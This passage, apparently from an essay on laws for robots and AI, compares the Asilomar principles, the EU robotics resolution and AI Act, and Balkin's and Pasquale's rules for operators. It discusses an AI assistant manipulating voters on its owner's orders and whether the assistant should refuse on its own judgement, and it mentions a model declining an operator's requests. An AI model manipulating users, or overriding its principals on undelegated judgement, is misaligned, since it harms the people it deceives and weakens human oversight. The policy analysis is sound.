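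Such a list is hard to write for a flexible machine. Greene compared it with a boss telling an employee to go and solve a problem, without adding that the employee mustn't murder anybody, break the law or spend all the company's money. Those limits are unspoken and fairly loose but very important, and Greene asked how anyone could delegate a task to an open-ended machine "without delegating everything". He expected the principle to become especially hard to implement once systems behaved more flexibly, as AI agents now do. A language model can list the unspoken limits if asked, so writing them all down is less pressing than it was in 2017, but people still have to trust the system to keep to them when breaking one would finish the job sooner.

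Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought the principle came too late for some systems. In Conn's *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), he said that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines". His examples were stock trading, where he said AI makes over 85% of trades, along with power plants, the electric grid, traffic lights and, in some cases, military nuclear response. People are too slow to follow these systems and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. He gave no source for the 85%, and much automated trading follows rules that people wrote, so people have lost less control than his phrase suggests.

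Somebody chose to let machines trade, so on Greene's reading nobody has broken Principle 16. But a trader cannot reconsider that choice during a trade that lasts a fraction of a second. Yampolskiy's objection is strongest here, because the principle covers handing a decision over but not taking it back. He added that people would want to step in only where a machine's decision differed from the one they would have made with enough time, data and intelligence. Working out when that happens is the unsolved problem of aligning AI with human values.

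At least one signatory, Roman Yampolskiy, did not expect human control to last. In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), he said that "intelligence and control are inversely related" and that people would lose all control over superintelligent systems. He signed because he thought it was important to show that leaders in the field took the issues seriously, and because he thought the principles pointed to the right research.

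In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, did not think people needed meaningful control over everything. He said that how much they need depends on the decision. This objection applies to a stricter rule than the one the conference adopted, because Principle 16 lets people delegate as much as they like. His example is more of a problem for the principle. A driver who swerves by reflex and hits another car has had an accident, and nobody can blame them. If a driverless car makes the same movement, the harm looks premeditated because somebody programmed or trained the car in advance, and the law treats premeditated harm very differently. Lin said that without human control, it can be unclear who is responsible.

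The Asilomar responsibility principle calls designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, but it does not make them liable for damage. Greene still valued the principle because engineers, managers and legislators can each easily say that safety is somebody else's job.

John Havens, who directed an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, worried about people having control only on paper. He thought the most dangerous arrangement was telling them to sit there because the system works 99% of the time. Murphy and Woods wrote their transfer law for people left out of the loop in this way, but a company that sets up a driverless car like this still satisfies Principle 16, because it has chosen how to delegate.

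### Limits on the people in control

Under Principle 17, Non-subversion, the power that comes with controlling "highly advanced AI systems" should "respect and improve" the social and civic processes that keep a society healthy, and should not subvert them.

The non-subversion principle differs from most rules in Asimov's tradition because it assumes that control works and is aimed at people whose AI does exactly what they want. Lin recalled the author Sam Harris saying on stage that even a perfect AI handed down by God could be misused. But the principle's grammatical subject is "power", so it doesn't identify who must follow it. Owners and operators are the obvious candidates, and a government that controls an AI system would also count.

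The non-subversion principle sets no threshold for "highly advanced" AI, and it probably would not apply to somebody who damages public debate by flooding a social network with thousands of crude automated accounts. "Respect" and "improve" are also different demands. A company can respect elections by leaving them alone, but to improve them it has to decide what a better election would be and act on that view. Taken literally, the principle encourages the people with the most powerful AI to reform society's institutions.

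Hibbard objected to the mention of a healthy society because people disagree about what that is, so the principle can mean many different things. Without transparency, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to pick a reasonable meaning. He did not mention that the principle also provides no court, regulator or board to decide whether subversion has occurred, and gives nobody the right to refuse to help.

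The non-subversion principle has been discussed less than Principle 16. Greene, Lin and Yampolskiy did not comment on it in their interviews. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists an article on human control but none with a title about non-subversion.

### An owner's order before an election

The two principles can conflict. Suppose the lawful owner of a popular AI assistant orders it, a week before a close election, to discourage one party's supporters from voting. When they ask about the election, the assistant dwells on the queues at polling stations and their own candidate's failings. Everything it tells them is true, and no law forbids this.

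The owner complies with Principle 16, because he chose both the objective and to delegate the persuasion to the assistant. He clearly breaches Principle 17, since he is using his control of an AI system to subvert an election. This is a breach even though his order is legal, so Principle 17 restricts him more than Etzioni's rule, which would only require the assistant to obey the law.

It is much harder to say who may refuse. If the assistant declined on its own judgement, it would be making a decision that nobody had delegated to it, which is what Principle 16 is meant to prevent. If its designers had built it to turn down such orders, the refusal would come from a human choice and satisfy both principles. But the owner could then tell the designers to remove the safeguard. Both he and the designers are humans choosing how to delegate, and the text doesn't rank them. An engineer could refuse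 and cite Principle 17, but nothing in the list would protect her job.

The assistant's users are also humans, and they asked it for information about the election, not to influence whether they voted. If Principle 16 protects their choice about what to delegate, it forbids the owner's order too, and the conflict disappears. This is the more attractive reading, but the wording doesn't require it. The owner could reply that people accepted his terms when they started using his product, a possibility Conn raised with Greene.

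The owner might also claim to be improving the civic process, and he may sincerely believe that the other party would abolish elections if it won. The principle does not specify who decides whether he is right, so his opinion of his own conduct carries as much weight as anyone else's.

Hibbard had this kind of danger in mind when he pointed to the use of big data in the American presidential campaigns of 2008, 2012 and 2016. He expected that AI companions would one day manipulate people's opinions and put extreme pressure on them to conform. Under his transparency rule, the owner would have to publish what the assistant was for and how it worked, so voters and the rival party could see the order. But publication would not reverse the order within a week, and somebody would have to make the owner publish. Hibbard wanted governments to detect undeclared systems by their heavy use of processors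 and electricity and their need for data about the world.

### From voluntary principles to law

Greene defended agreeing on loose principles early. He argued that in 2017 people could still say honestly that the most powerful AI should serve everyone, because nobody knew which company or country would get it first. "As soon as that power lands in somebody's hands", he said, they might feel differently. He wanted the norm in place before anyone had a strong interest in breaking it. Lin was less hopeful, saying that norms were much better than nothing, but that if they were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

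Signatories of the principles included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. On 30 August 2018 the California Senate voted 39 to 0 for the Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018), a resolution that supports the principles as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the endorsement historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

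Five years later, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) proposed endorsing the principles again. A California Assembly committee analysis called it "virtually identical" to the earlier resolution and described the principles as still relevant, although it also said that several technological lifetimes had passed. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to 0 in August 2023 and sent it to the Senate, which referred it to its judiciary committee. The legislative record shows no further action.

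According to the 2023 resolution, 5,720 people had signed the principles, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers. More than two years later, the institute's page still showed the same total. It also listed a newer statement calling for something quite different, which had over 106,000 signatures.

The institute had begun to change course in March 2023 with an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was still a request to companies, but unlike Principles 16 and 17, it called for a specific act by a specific group. In October 2023 the institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice called for three concrete American policies. The newer statement, from autumn 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is broad scientific consensus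 that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Its backers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By autumn 2026 it had 134,015 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*.

When Anthropic refused the Department of War's ultimatum in February 2026, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark praised the company. But in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers had to turn such voluntary limits into law.

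A few days later, the institute and a coalition of other groups announced a successor to the Asilomar list. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) keeps the wording about "how and whether to delegate" but drops the part about human-chosen objectives. It adds much of what Principle 16 lacked:

- Humans should have the "authority and capacity" to understand, guide, forbid and override AI systems.
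- Human operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly.
- Major decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree".
- Developers and deployers are liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and nobody may use AI as a shield against liability.
- Executives responsible for catastrophic harm, or for prohibited systems aimed at children, should face criminal penalties.

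The supporters have changed along with the demands. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the coalition's own site, displays logos including those of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Many who signed in 2017 could follow the principles in their own laboratories, but a teachers' union has no such laboratory, so it asks legislators to bind the companies.

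Even so, the declaration would not easily stop the owner who interferes with an election. The operator controls the off-switch, and here the owner is the operator. The criminal penalties cover other kinds of harm, and the liability for defects may not apply because the assistant is working as he intended. The closest provision requires AI to be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests", but the declaration does not say who decides whether an interest is perverse, and Principle 17 has the same gap.

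The institute kept pressing governments through 2026. In September, heads of state published a joint call for control of frontier AI models. The institute's response, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), urged immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The Asilomar list had asked only for "strict safety and control measures" on such systems. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the British bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

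## The European Parliament's resolution on robotics (2017)

On 16 February 2017, a month after the Asilomar meeting, the European Parliament adopted a resolution that directly addressed Asimov's laws. It called for common European rules on robots, with a charter for the people who design, study and use them. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, wrote the report on which the resolution was based. In *A European perspective on robot law*, she told Weng that she was not a scientist and had studied classical literature, taught until 1989 and then held several ministerial posts.

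The resolution is a request rather than a law, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally proposes legislation and Parliament can only ask it to. The Commission did not have to comply but had to give reasons if it refused (Insurance Journal, 2017). The charter has even less force, since Parliament wanted the Commission to consider the charter's principles when proposing laws, and its code of conduct for engineers is voluntary.

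Competition was part of the motive for the European Parliament's resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The resolution listed the United States, Japan, China and South Korea as countries that were considering or already taking action, and members did not want Europe to have to follow standards set elsewhere. South Korea had started ten years earlier with its Robot Ethics Charter.

### Three vote counts

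Sources disagree on the vote count. Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack, a site that follows EU procedures, has the same figures. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics* gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. *Delvaux report adopted*, on the bioethics site Gènéthique, gives 313 to 285 with 20 abstentions.

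All three vote counts are real and come from the same day. According to the Polish edition of the European Parliament's official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), Parliament passed the whole resolution by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The count of 451 to 138 comes from a vote on one word, "strictly", in a passage about who could be strictly liable for what a robot does. The third count comes from a failed attempt to delete the clause on "electronic persons", which 285 members supported and 313 opposed.

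The resolution passed with 20 votes more than it needed, not 75 as the mistaken summary suggests. The minutes record that it needed a qualified majority, which for a request of this kind means more than half of all members, at the time 376 out of 751. Members had voted down a passage calling for a debate on a basic income. In EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), Delvaux said she was pleased with the adoption but disappointed that liberal and right-wing groups would not consider what robots might do to jobs.

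### Asimov's laws, directed at people

The resolution refers to Asimov in recital T, one of the reasons listed before its requests. Under this recital, his laws apply to the people who design, produce and operate robots, even robots with "built-in autonomy and self-learning", because the laws "cannot be converted into machine code". A footnote quotes all four laws, including the Zeroth, and misdates "Runaround" to 1943.

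Delvaux's 2016 draft had directed the laws at people only "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". The Oxford Martin School (2016), a research institute at Oxford University, called this recital "eyebrow-raising", though it found the draft far more sedate than the headlines about it. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) lists the committee's proposed changes, including two to the recital. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, wanted to delete it. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni wanted to drop the words about self-awareness and add that Asimov's laws should govern the processes that give robots autonomy and the ability to learn. The final wording adopts most of their proposal.

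Under the draft, the laws would apparently have applied directly to any robot that became self-aware, and it would have had to obey any human being. Anderson and Sloman had objected to the laws for robots of that kind. The draft also offered no test of self-awareness, and its argument did not support using self-awareness as the time limit, because a robot could be self-aware before anyone had found a way to program the First Law. The final text never transfers the laws to robots. Under that text, the maker of a robot that learned a dangerous habit after leaving the factory also cannot reply that the laws were meant for simpler machines.

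Recital T is still an odd way to make the point. A designer can follow a version of the First Law by not building robots that injure people. But applying the Second Law to designers would mean building robots that obey everybody, which nothing else in the resolution calls for. The reason about machine code is also weaker now, because some robots run on models that can process rules in plain language, without anyone converting them. The charter's reason is better because it does not depend on what software can process. Under the charter, a code for robotics research should treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents".

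### Orders and refusals in the charter

The charter's working rules are in two "licences", which are lists of instructions and not permits that somebody issues. Four rules for users bear on orders:

- Users can expect a robot to perform "any task for which it has been explicitly designed".
- They may not use a robot in a way that contravenes "ethical or legal principles and standards".
- They may not collect, use or disclose personal information without the explicit consent of the person concerned.
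- They may not modify a robot "to enable it to function as a weapon".

The rules for designers include these:

- They should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as far as reasonable design objectives allow.
- They should make sure that a robot operates in accordance with local, national and international law and ethical principles.
- They may not deploy a robot without safeguarding the "safety, efficacy and reversibility" of its operation.
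- They should get a research ethics committee's approval before testing a robot in a real environment.

The rule about designed tasks is the charter's closest equivalent to the Second Law. Asimov's robot must obey an order because a human gave it, while the charter entitles users only to a robot that does what it was designed to do. Someone who tells a robot vacuum cleaner to carry a child upstairs has no grounds for complaint under the charter when it doesn't. Every user has the same entitlement, so the charter, like the British principles, gives no way to choose between an owner and a visitor who want different things. The rule also assumes that a robot has a fixed list of functions. A general-purpose robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list, so the rule could entitle its users to almost everything or almost nothing.

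A user must not order a robot to do anything unlawful. If one does, the designer's duty to make the robot operate lawfully applies. Suppose a nurse tells a care robot to keep filming while she washes a patient who has not agreed to be filmed. She is breaking her licence, which mentions switching off video monitors during intimate procedures, and the designer should have prevented the robot from complying. But filming is a task the robot was built for, and users have a right to expect a robot to perform such tasks. The sensible reading is that this right does not cover forbidden uses, though the charter does not say so. Its introduction refers to decisions made "in accordance with a pre-set hierarchy of values", which the charter never sets.

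The resolution's principles for researchers include the line "robots should not harm a human", which resembles Asimov's First Law in making the robot the grammatical subject. Members voted on this line separately and kept it by 550 to 58. Read together with recital T, it has to be a duty on the researcher. Like Murphy and Woods's deployment law, it leaves out Asimov's clause about inaction.

The charter asks for both Etzioni's off switch and Nadella's means of undoing harm, and it describes the second in more detail than Nadella did. A "reversibility model" specifies which of the robot's actions can be reversed and how, so that a user can undo the last step or several steps and return to a good state. This is much more useful for a robot that stacks boxes than for one that gives injections. The charter has no rule for actions that the model marks as irreversible. An obvious rule would require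 the robot to ask a person before each one. Taken literally, the ban on deploying a robot without safeguarding reversibility would keep surgical robots out of hospitals. Parliament cannot have meant this, because elsewhere in the resolution it welcomed them, provided that a human surgeon always makes the final decision to carry out the treatment.

The charter's wording on kill switches is softer than the term suggests, because "reasonable design objectives" gives a manufacturer room to leave one out. There is sometimes good reason to do so, since a robot lifting a patient should not go limp when somebody presses a button. "Opt-out" suggests that the switch is for whoever is dealing with the robot, including the patient, which would answer a question that Etzioni left open, but the charter does not develop the idea.

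The British rule on weapons applied to designers and made an exception for national security. The European charter instead prohibits users from turning a robot into a weapon, with no exception, but does not explicitly ban designing one. Designers only have to take into account "the need not to harm" or injure users. This is partly because the resolution deals with civil robots. Even so, the charter restricts a company that sells an armed guard robot to a shopping centre less than a customer who arms a household robot.

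The ethics committee offers a more promising basis for refusing unsafe work. It can decline to approve a test, and if it later finds researchers working unethically, it should consider withdrawing approval and having the research suspended or stopped. An engineer whose manager wants to test an unsafe robot on a ward could therefore cite the missing approval as well as her own conscience, which is more than the British principles or the Asilomar list would give her. However, these protections cover only research, and only in organisations that choose to follow the charter.

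Some of the wording resembles that of earlier rule sets. The charter wants designers to use "processes which ensure their safety and security", which differs from the British safety principle by one verb. The line about responsible agents is also close to a British one. The call for "the highest ethical and professional conduct" resembles Murphy and Woods's deployment law. Two other passages, one on "smooth human-robot joint action" and one on how quickly a driver can react when a car unexpectedly hands back control, deal with the subject of their transfer law. Parliament credited neither group. It said its own Scientific Foresight Unit had helped with the charter and mentioned consultation with a European research project on robotics and neuroscience, so a common literature may explain the overlap.

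### Simple tools or electronic persons

Recital T and the charter keep responsibility with people, but other parts of the resolution move away from that position. Under recital AB, the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered "simple tools in the hands of other actors" such as the manufacturer, owner or user. The British drafters had called robots "just tools" without making this depend on autonomy. Recital AB was contested, and members voted 452 to 131 to keep it.

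Parliament noted in several recitals that, under existing rules, somebody pays when a victim can trace the harm to a particular person who could have foreseen and avoided it. Product liability covers defects, but the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience may cause harm that nobody foresaw and that no defect explains. Parliament concluded that the traditional rules would then fail to identify who must pay.

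Paragraph 56 puts responsibility on people rather than the robot, in proportion to the instructions they gave it and to its autonomy. The longer somebody trains a robot, the more responsible the trainer becomes. The paragraph adds that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". Members voted separately on those words and kept them, although they had cut a time limit from recital T.

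Paragraph 59 lists options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for those who pay into it and a public register of robots. The last option is "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". An earlier wording, which MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017) quotes, referred to electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", but the adopted clause mentions no rights.

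Even so, the clause dominated public debate. The Robohub opinion piece *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called it a great shame that most headlines were about personhood when the code of conduct for roboticists was more important. A study for the European Parliament's own Policy Department had also urged members to resist a legal personality "based on science fiction".

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personality. They rejected the premise that nobody could prove who was liable, which they thought overrated what even the best robots could do. They also argued that none of the legal models for such a status would work. A robot with the status of a human being would have human rights, such as the right to dignity, which would conflict with the rights of actual people. The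 status of a company would not fit because human beings always represent and direct a company. A trust, the English arrangement in which one party manages property for another, also ultimately needs a human being.

Supporters of the idea also compare it with company law, but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the law already treats some non-humans, such as limited companies, as persons when that is convenient, without implying that they have feelings. In practice, they argue, a victim would know whom to claim against without first working out whether the programmer, the owner or the trainer was at fault. Delvaux said in a press release, reprinted in FIAMC's *Robots*, that the aim was to keep robots "in the service of humans".

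The supporters' reason is fair, but it doesn't require a new kind of legal person. A robot owns nothing, so any money it paid out would come from the people who had paid into its fund. Paragraph 59 reflects this, since the register would list the contributors' names. Compulsory insurance, which is on the same list and already works for cars, would give the victim the same certainty. Personality could add a way for the humans behind the robot to limit what they owe, but this would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, under which victims should not get less for injuries because the agent was not human. The experts were less convincing when they dismissed the problem of proof. A patient hurt by a learning machine does struggle to show what went wrong inside it, and the EU later accepted this when it rewrote its law.

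Parliament itself dropped the idea. Its October 2020 resolution on liability for AI started from the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### What became law

The resolution asked for a directive on civil law rules for robots, but none followed in that form. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports one early response, that EU law already applied to robots through its rules on machinery, product safety, medical devices and civil aviation. Some members were also in no hurry to regulate. In the debate on 15 February, Boni said that this was "not the time for strong regulation" and that he preferred soft law (European Parliament, 2017).

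Binding rules came seven years later, in two separate acts. In 2017 Parliament had wanted to guarantee human control of intelligent machines "at all times", but the AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those in medical devices or recruitment. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it with a button or something similar. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

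The operator appoints the person who can stop the machine, which the earlier lists left unspecified. A hospital, for example, must give a suitably trained nurse the authority to overrule a diagnostic system. The patient has no such authority, and if the hospital itself is misusing the system, the overseer is its employee. As in the charter, refusing is left to people, not the machine, but the Act imposes fines for failing to make refusal possible. The Act entirely excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, a wider exception than the British one, which applied only to the rule on weapons.

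The AI Act began taking effect in stages in August 2024. Its oversight duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under that proposal, the oversight duty could reach surgical robots more than eleven years after Parliament asked for human control.

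The second act, also from 2024, is a new product liability directive, which replaces the 1985 one that Parliament had found inadequate. It takes up much of the 2017 complaint:

- Software, including AI, now counts as a product.
- Courts judging whether a product is defective have to consider its ability to go on learning after sale.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence.
- When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link, and the company then has to rebut it.

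Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It addresses the problem of the learning robot by making claims against the manufacturer easier to prove, without relying on a legal status for robots or a compulsory fund.

The directive covers defective products, but a robot can do harm without being defective. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a third measure for some of those cases, an AI liability directive. It would have helped victims who had to prove that somebody, such as an operator, was at fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

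Fault by an operator therefore remains a matter for each country's own law. Boddington's drinking robot, for example, spills nothing and works as designed, so the manufacturer has a good defence. A patient who falls on the way to the toilet would have to show that the hospital used the robot carelessly. Depending on the country, she may have to do so without any of the help that the new directive would have given her against the manufacturer.

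## Laws of robotics that legal scholars wrote for operators

Europe's new rules make it easier to claim against a robot's manufacturer than against the organisation that uses it. Two American law professors had started with the users instead. Jack Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale, wrote laws for the organisations that operate AI systems. Frank Pasquale, then at Brooklyn Law School, wrote laws about what people should not build or hand over to a machine.

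### The people behind the robot

In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, Balkin (2016) applied Asimov's phrase "laws of robotics" to the rules of law and policy that people should follow when they use robots, algorithms and AI agents. He presented his laws in a lecture at Ohio State University in October 2016 and published them in the university's law journal in 2017.

Balkin thought people missed this because of what he called the homunculus fallacy, the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program. In his view, someone whose loan application is rejected by a bank's software should hold the bank responsible, even if she feels that the software disliked her.

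The substitution effect helps explain why the mistake is easy to make. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) argued that people rarely confuse robots with living things, but let them stand in for people in some respects and for some purposes, much as margarine stands in for butter. A soldier mourns a bomb-disposal robot, and a patient blames the surgical robot for a botched operation. Organisations also deliberately substitute robots for people. An army may prefer robots because using them avoids casualties, and an employer because they won't join a union. People who deal with the robot easily lose sight of those who deployed it.

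Balkin's account of the homunculus fallacy, the belief that a little person inside the machine makes its decisions, needs a small update because language models now sometimes decline requests that their operators want them to carry out, as Claude did with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The developer's training explains these refusals, so two organisations, the developer and the operator, often shape what one machine does. Balkin's loyalty law binds the operator and leaves the developer's role unclear.

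He proposed three laws:

- Loyalty: operators are "information fiduciaries" with "special duties of good faith and fair dealing" towards their end-users, clients and customers.
- Public duty: private businesses that are not information fiduciaries still have duties to the general public.
- Nuisance: the main public duty is not to be an "algorithmic nuisance", which means not using superior information, monitoring and computing power to push the costs of a business onto the public.

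Balkin derives transparency, due process and accountability from these three, so he gives them no laws of their own.

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act loyally on another person's behalf, such as a doctor or a lawyer. Patients tell doctors things that could hurt them if disclosed, cannot judge the doctor's work and have little choice but to trust the doctor. Balkin (2018) argued in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society* that people are in a similar position with search engines, social networks and talking household devices. Anyone who speaks to Amazon's Alexa, he wrote, is speaking to a corporation and not simply to a kitchen appliance. He compared such devices to Jeeves, the valet in P.G. Wodehouse's stories, who sees every foolish thing his employer does and has to keep quiet about it.

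The concept also has a constitutional purpose. American companies can argue that collecting and selling data is speech, which the First Amendment protects from regulation. But states already regulate how doctors and lawyers use confidential information from patients and clients, because those exchanges are not part of public debate. If a technology company is also a fiduciary, governments can regulate its use of data for the same reason.

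### What an operator may not order

Suppose the company behind a kitchen voice assistant tells it to listen for signs that the user is short of money, and then to recommend an expensive loan from a business partner. Asimov's robot would have to work out whether the loan would harm her. Etzioni's first rule would allow the order if the law let the company do this. Under Balkin's loyalty law, which at minimum requires that companies not "act like con artists", the order itself is wrong because the company has invited her trust and then used what it learned against her.

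This rule set deals more directly than any earlier one with conflicts between what an operator wants and what a user wants. It forbids the operator to turn the system against the user. The assistant itself has no role in enforcing this. Any refusal would come from an employee of the company, and if nobody refuses, the matter goes to a regulator or a court.

Balkin thought digital companies should have fewer duties than doctors, partly because many of them fund their services with money made from personal data, and partly because nobody expects a search engine to look out for their health. On that view, an assistant may not steer a user towards a bad loan, but it need not warn her about one she found herself. The point about health is weaker now that people take their symptoms to chatbots. But Balkin made the duties depend on the kind of service, so a system that gives medical advice would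 owe its users more than a search engine does.

The loyalty law also presupposes a contract, or something like one. A visitor whose conversation the speaker overhears has made no such agreement, so the law probably doesn't cover her, whereas Etzioni's confidentiality rule would. It is also unclear what loyalty requires when users give orders against their own interests. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) asks whether it should mean obedience or a pledge to decide in people's best interests. An obedient assistant would place a bet for a compulsive gambler who asked it to, while one acting in his best interests might decline, which raises Clarke's worry about paternalistic robots.

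Strangers have to rely on Balkin's nuisance law. He gives the example of a business with limited places to fill, whose model rejects many suitable applicants but rarely accepts an unsuitable one. That model is reasonable for the business, but when other businesses buy such scores and base their own judgements on them, the same people may be rejected repeatedly. Each business adds a little to the harm, like polluters of a shared river, and Balkin wants the law to make them all bear the cost.

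This idea is valuable because it covers harm that no single order causes. For the same reason, it is of little use to someone deciding whether to refuse an order. An engineer whose manager wants one more scoring model cannot show that this model is the nuisance, just as a small factory's foreman cannot show that his drain polluted the river. Only legislators and regulators can see the total harm.

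### Can a company be loyal to its users?

Balkin's proposal quickly became popular. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook sounded supportive, and the Data Care Act, a bill in Congress, would have written the idea into federal law. In *Balkanization on Balkinization*, a post on Balkin's blog, Pozen (2019) announced a dissent he had written with Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission. They thought the proposal was flawed, "likely beyond repair".

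Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agreed with Balkin that the dominant platforms required legal intervention. But they argued that his remedy would solve at most a small fraction of the problems, and only by undermining directors' duties to shareholders, the foundations of fiduciary law, or both. They also feared that it would make people complacent about the platforms' power and so delay stronger regulation.

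Their criticism matters a good deal for orders, because a company that makes its money from targeted advertising instructs its systems every day to serve advertisers in ways that somewhat harm users. A duty of loyalty that forbade those orders would end the business, while one that permitted them would prevent only swindles like the loan. Balkin's list of reduced duties suggests that he would permit most of these orders, so Khan and Pozen are probably right that his law would leave the business model intact. The law might still be worth enacting to stop the swindles.

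The objection from company law is weaker, and *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) tries to answer it. Directors may not break other laws to enrich shareholders, so if a statute required loyalty to users, complying would be part of the directors' job. Investment firms already owe duties to their clients while their directors answer to shareholders. *Corporate Law’s Duty of Data Loyalty* considers the objection partly addressed and lists two others: that loyalty is too vague and that it will not scale up to platforms. Tal Zarsky, who reviewed the 2018 article admiringly for Jotwell, also expected the rule about con artists to be hard to put into legal language.

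Congress did not pass the bill, so nobody has been able to test the fear of complacency. Balkin restated the theory in the *Harvard Law Review Forum* in 2020. According to the abstract in *Fiduciaries* (2020), he still based it on people's dependence on companies that can predict and control their behavior. A contributor to the LPE Project's symposium on the dispute suggested using the theory more modestly, as a framework for privacy legislation rather than a relationship that courts enforce.

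### Pasquale's four laws

In 2017 Pasquale wrote a comment on Balkin's lecture titled "Toward a Fourth Law of Robotics". Its abstract, reprinted in *Turing and a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017), describes a law meant to keep Balkin's three laws viable by preserving attribution, responsibility and explainability. Such a law is needed because a duty of loyalty does little for a user who cannot find out who runs the machine.

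He then built a set of his own around that law, which he published in the book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020):

- Complement: robotic systems and AI "should complement professionals, not replace them".
- Counterfeiting: they "should not counterfeit humanity".
- Arms races: they "should not intensify zero-sum arms races".
- Attribution: they "must always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)".

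In an excerpt from the book, Pasquale states that the laws bind the people who build robots, not the robots. That is not quite accurate for the complement law, because a builder cannot stop a hospital from buying a good diagnostic system and dismissing its doctors, so the law has to bind the hospital as well.

The arms race law covers autonomous weapons, automated cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. In The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019), Pasquale described the waste of each side building robots to detect whether the other side's robots are about to attack. An engineer could cite the law to refuse such work, but her refusal would not end the race, and her employer could reply that a rival will do the work anyway. Google made a similar argument when it dropped its weapons pledge. The law therefore needs rivals to agree to it together.

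Pasquale also compared his aims with Asimov's in *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity* (Brooklyn Law School, 2021), an interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger. Like Asimov, he wants robots to promote human welfare, but he also wants control over robotics to lie with a large and widely spread group of people. Keeping professionals in their jobs is one way to spread that control.

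### A doctor who can refuse

Pasquale's example in the interview is a family waiting outside an intensive care unit. A robot rolls out, tells them the patient has a 95% likelihood of dying within ten days, and asks whether they would like to explore ending treatment. He thinks the prediction could be very useful, but he objects to the hospital sending a machine to deliver it.

If the hospital is short of beds, its managers might order staff or the robot to raise ending treatment with every family as soon as the estimate passes 95%. If the robot has those conversations, the managers can carry out the order by changing a setting. The EU's AI Act would require a trained overseer for a high-risk system, but the hospital would appoint that overseer.

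Under the complement law, the estimate goes to a doctor. She may know that this patient's infection is unusual and that the software has probably processed few like it, or that a daughter is flying in tonight. If the managers tell her to have the conversation now, she can refuse, because her duty to the patient does not come from them and a licensing body outside the hospital can punish her for breaching it. They can send another doctor, but he has the same duty and could also lose his licence. The complement law forbids them to send the robot instead. Without that prohibition, the hospital could use the robot to get around the doctor's refusal. A teacher whose school tells her to pass on a program's marks without looking at them is in a similar position, though her profession's protection is often weaker.

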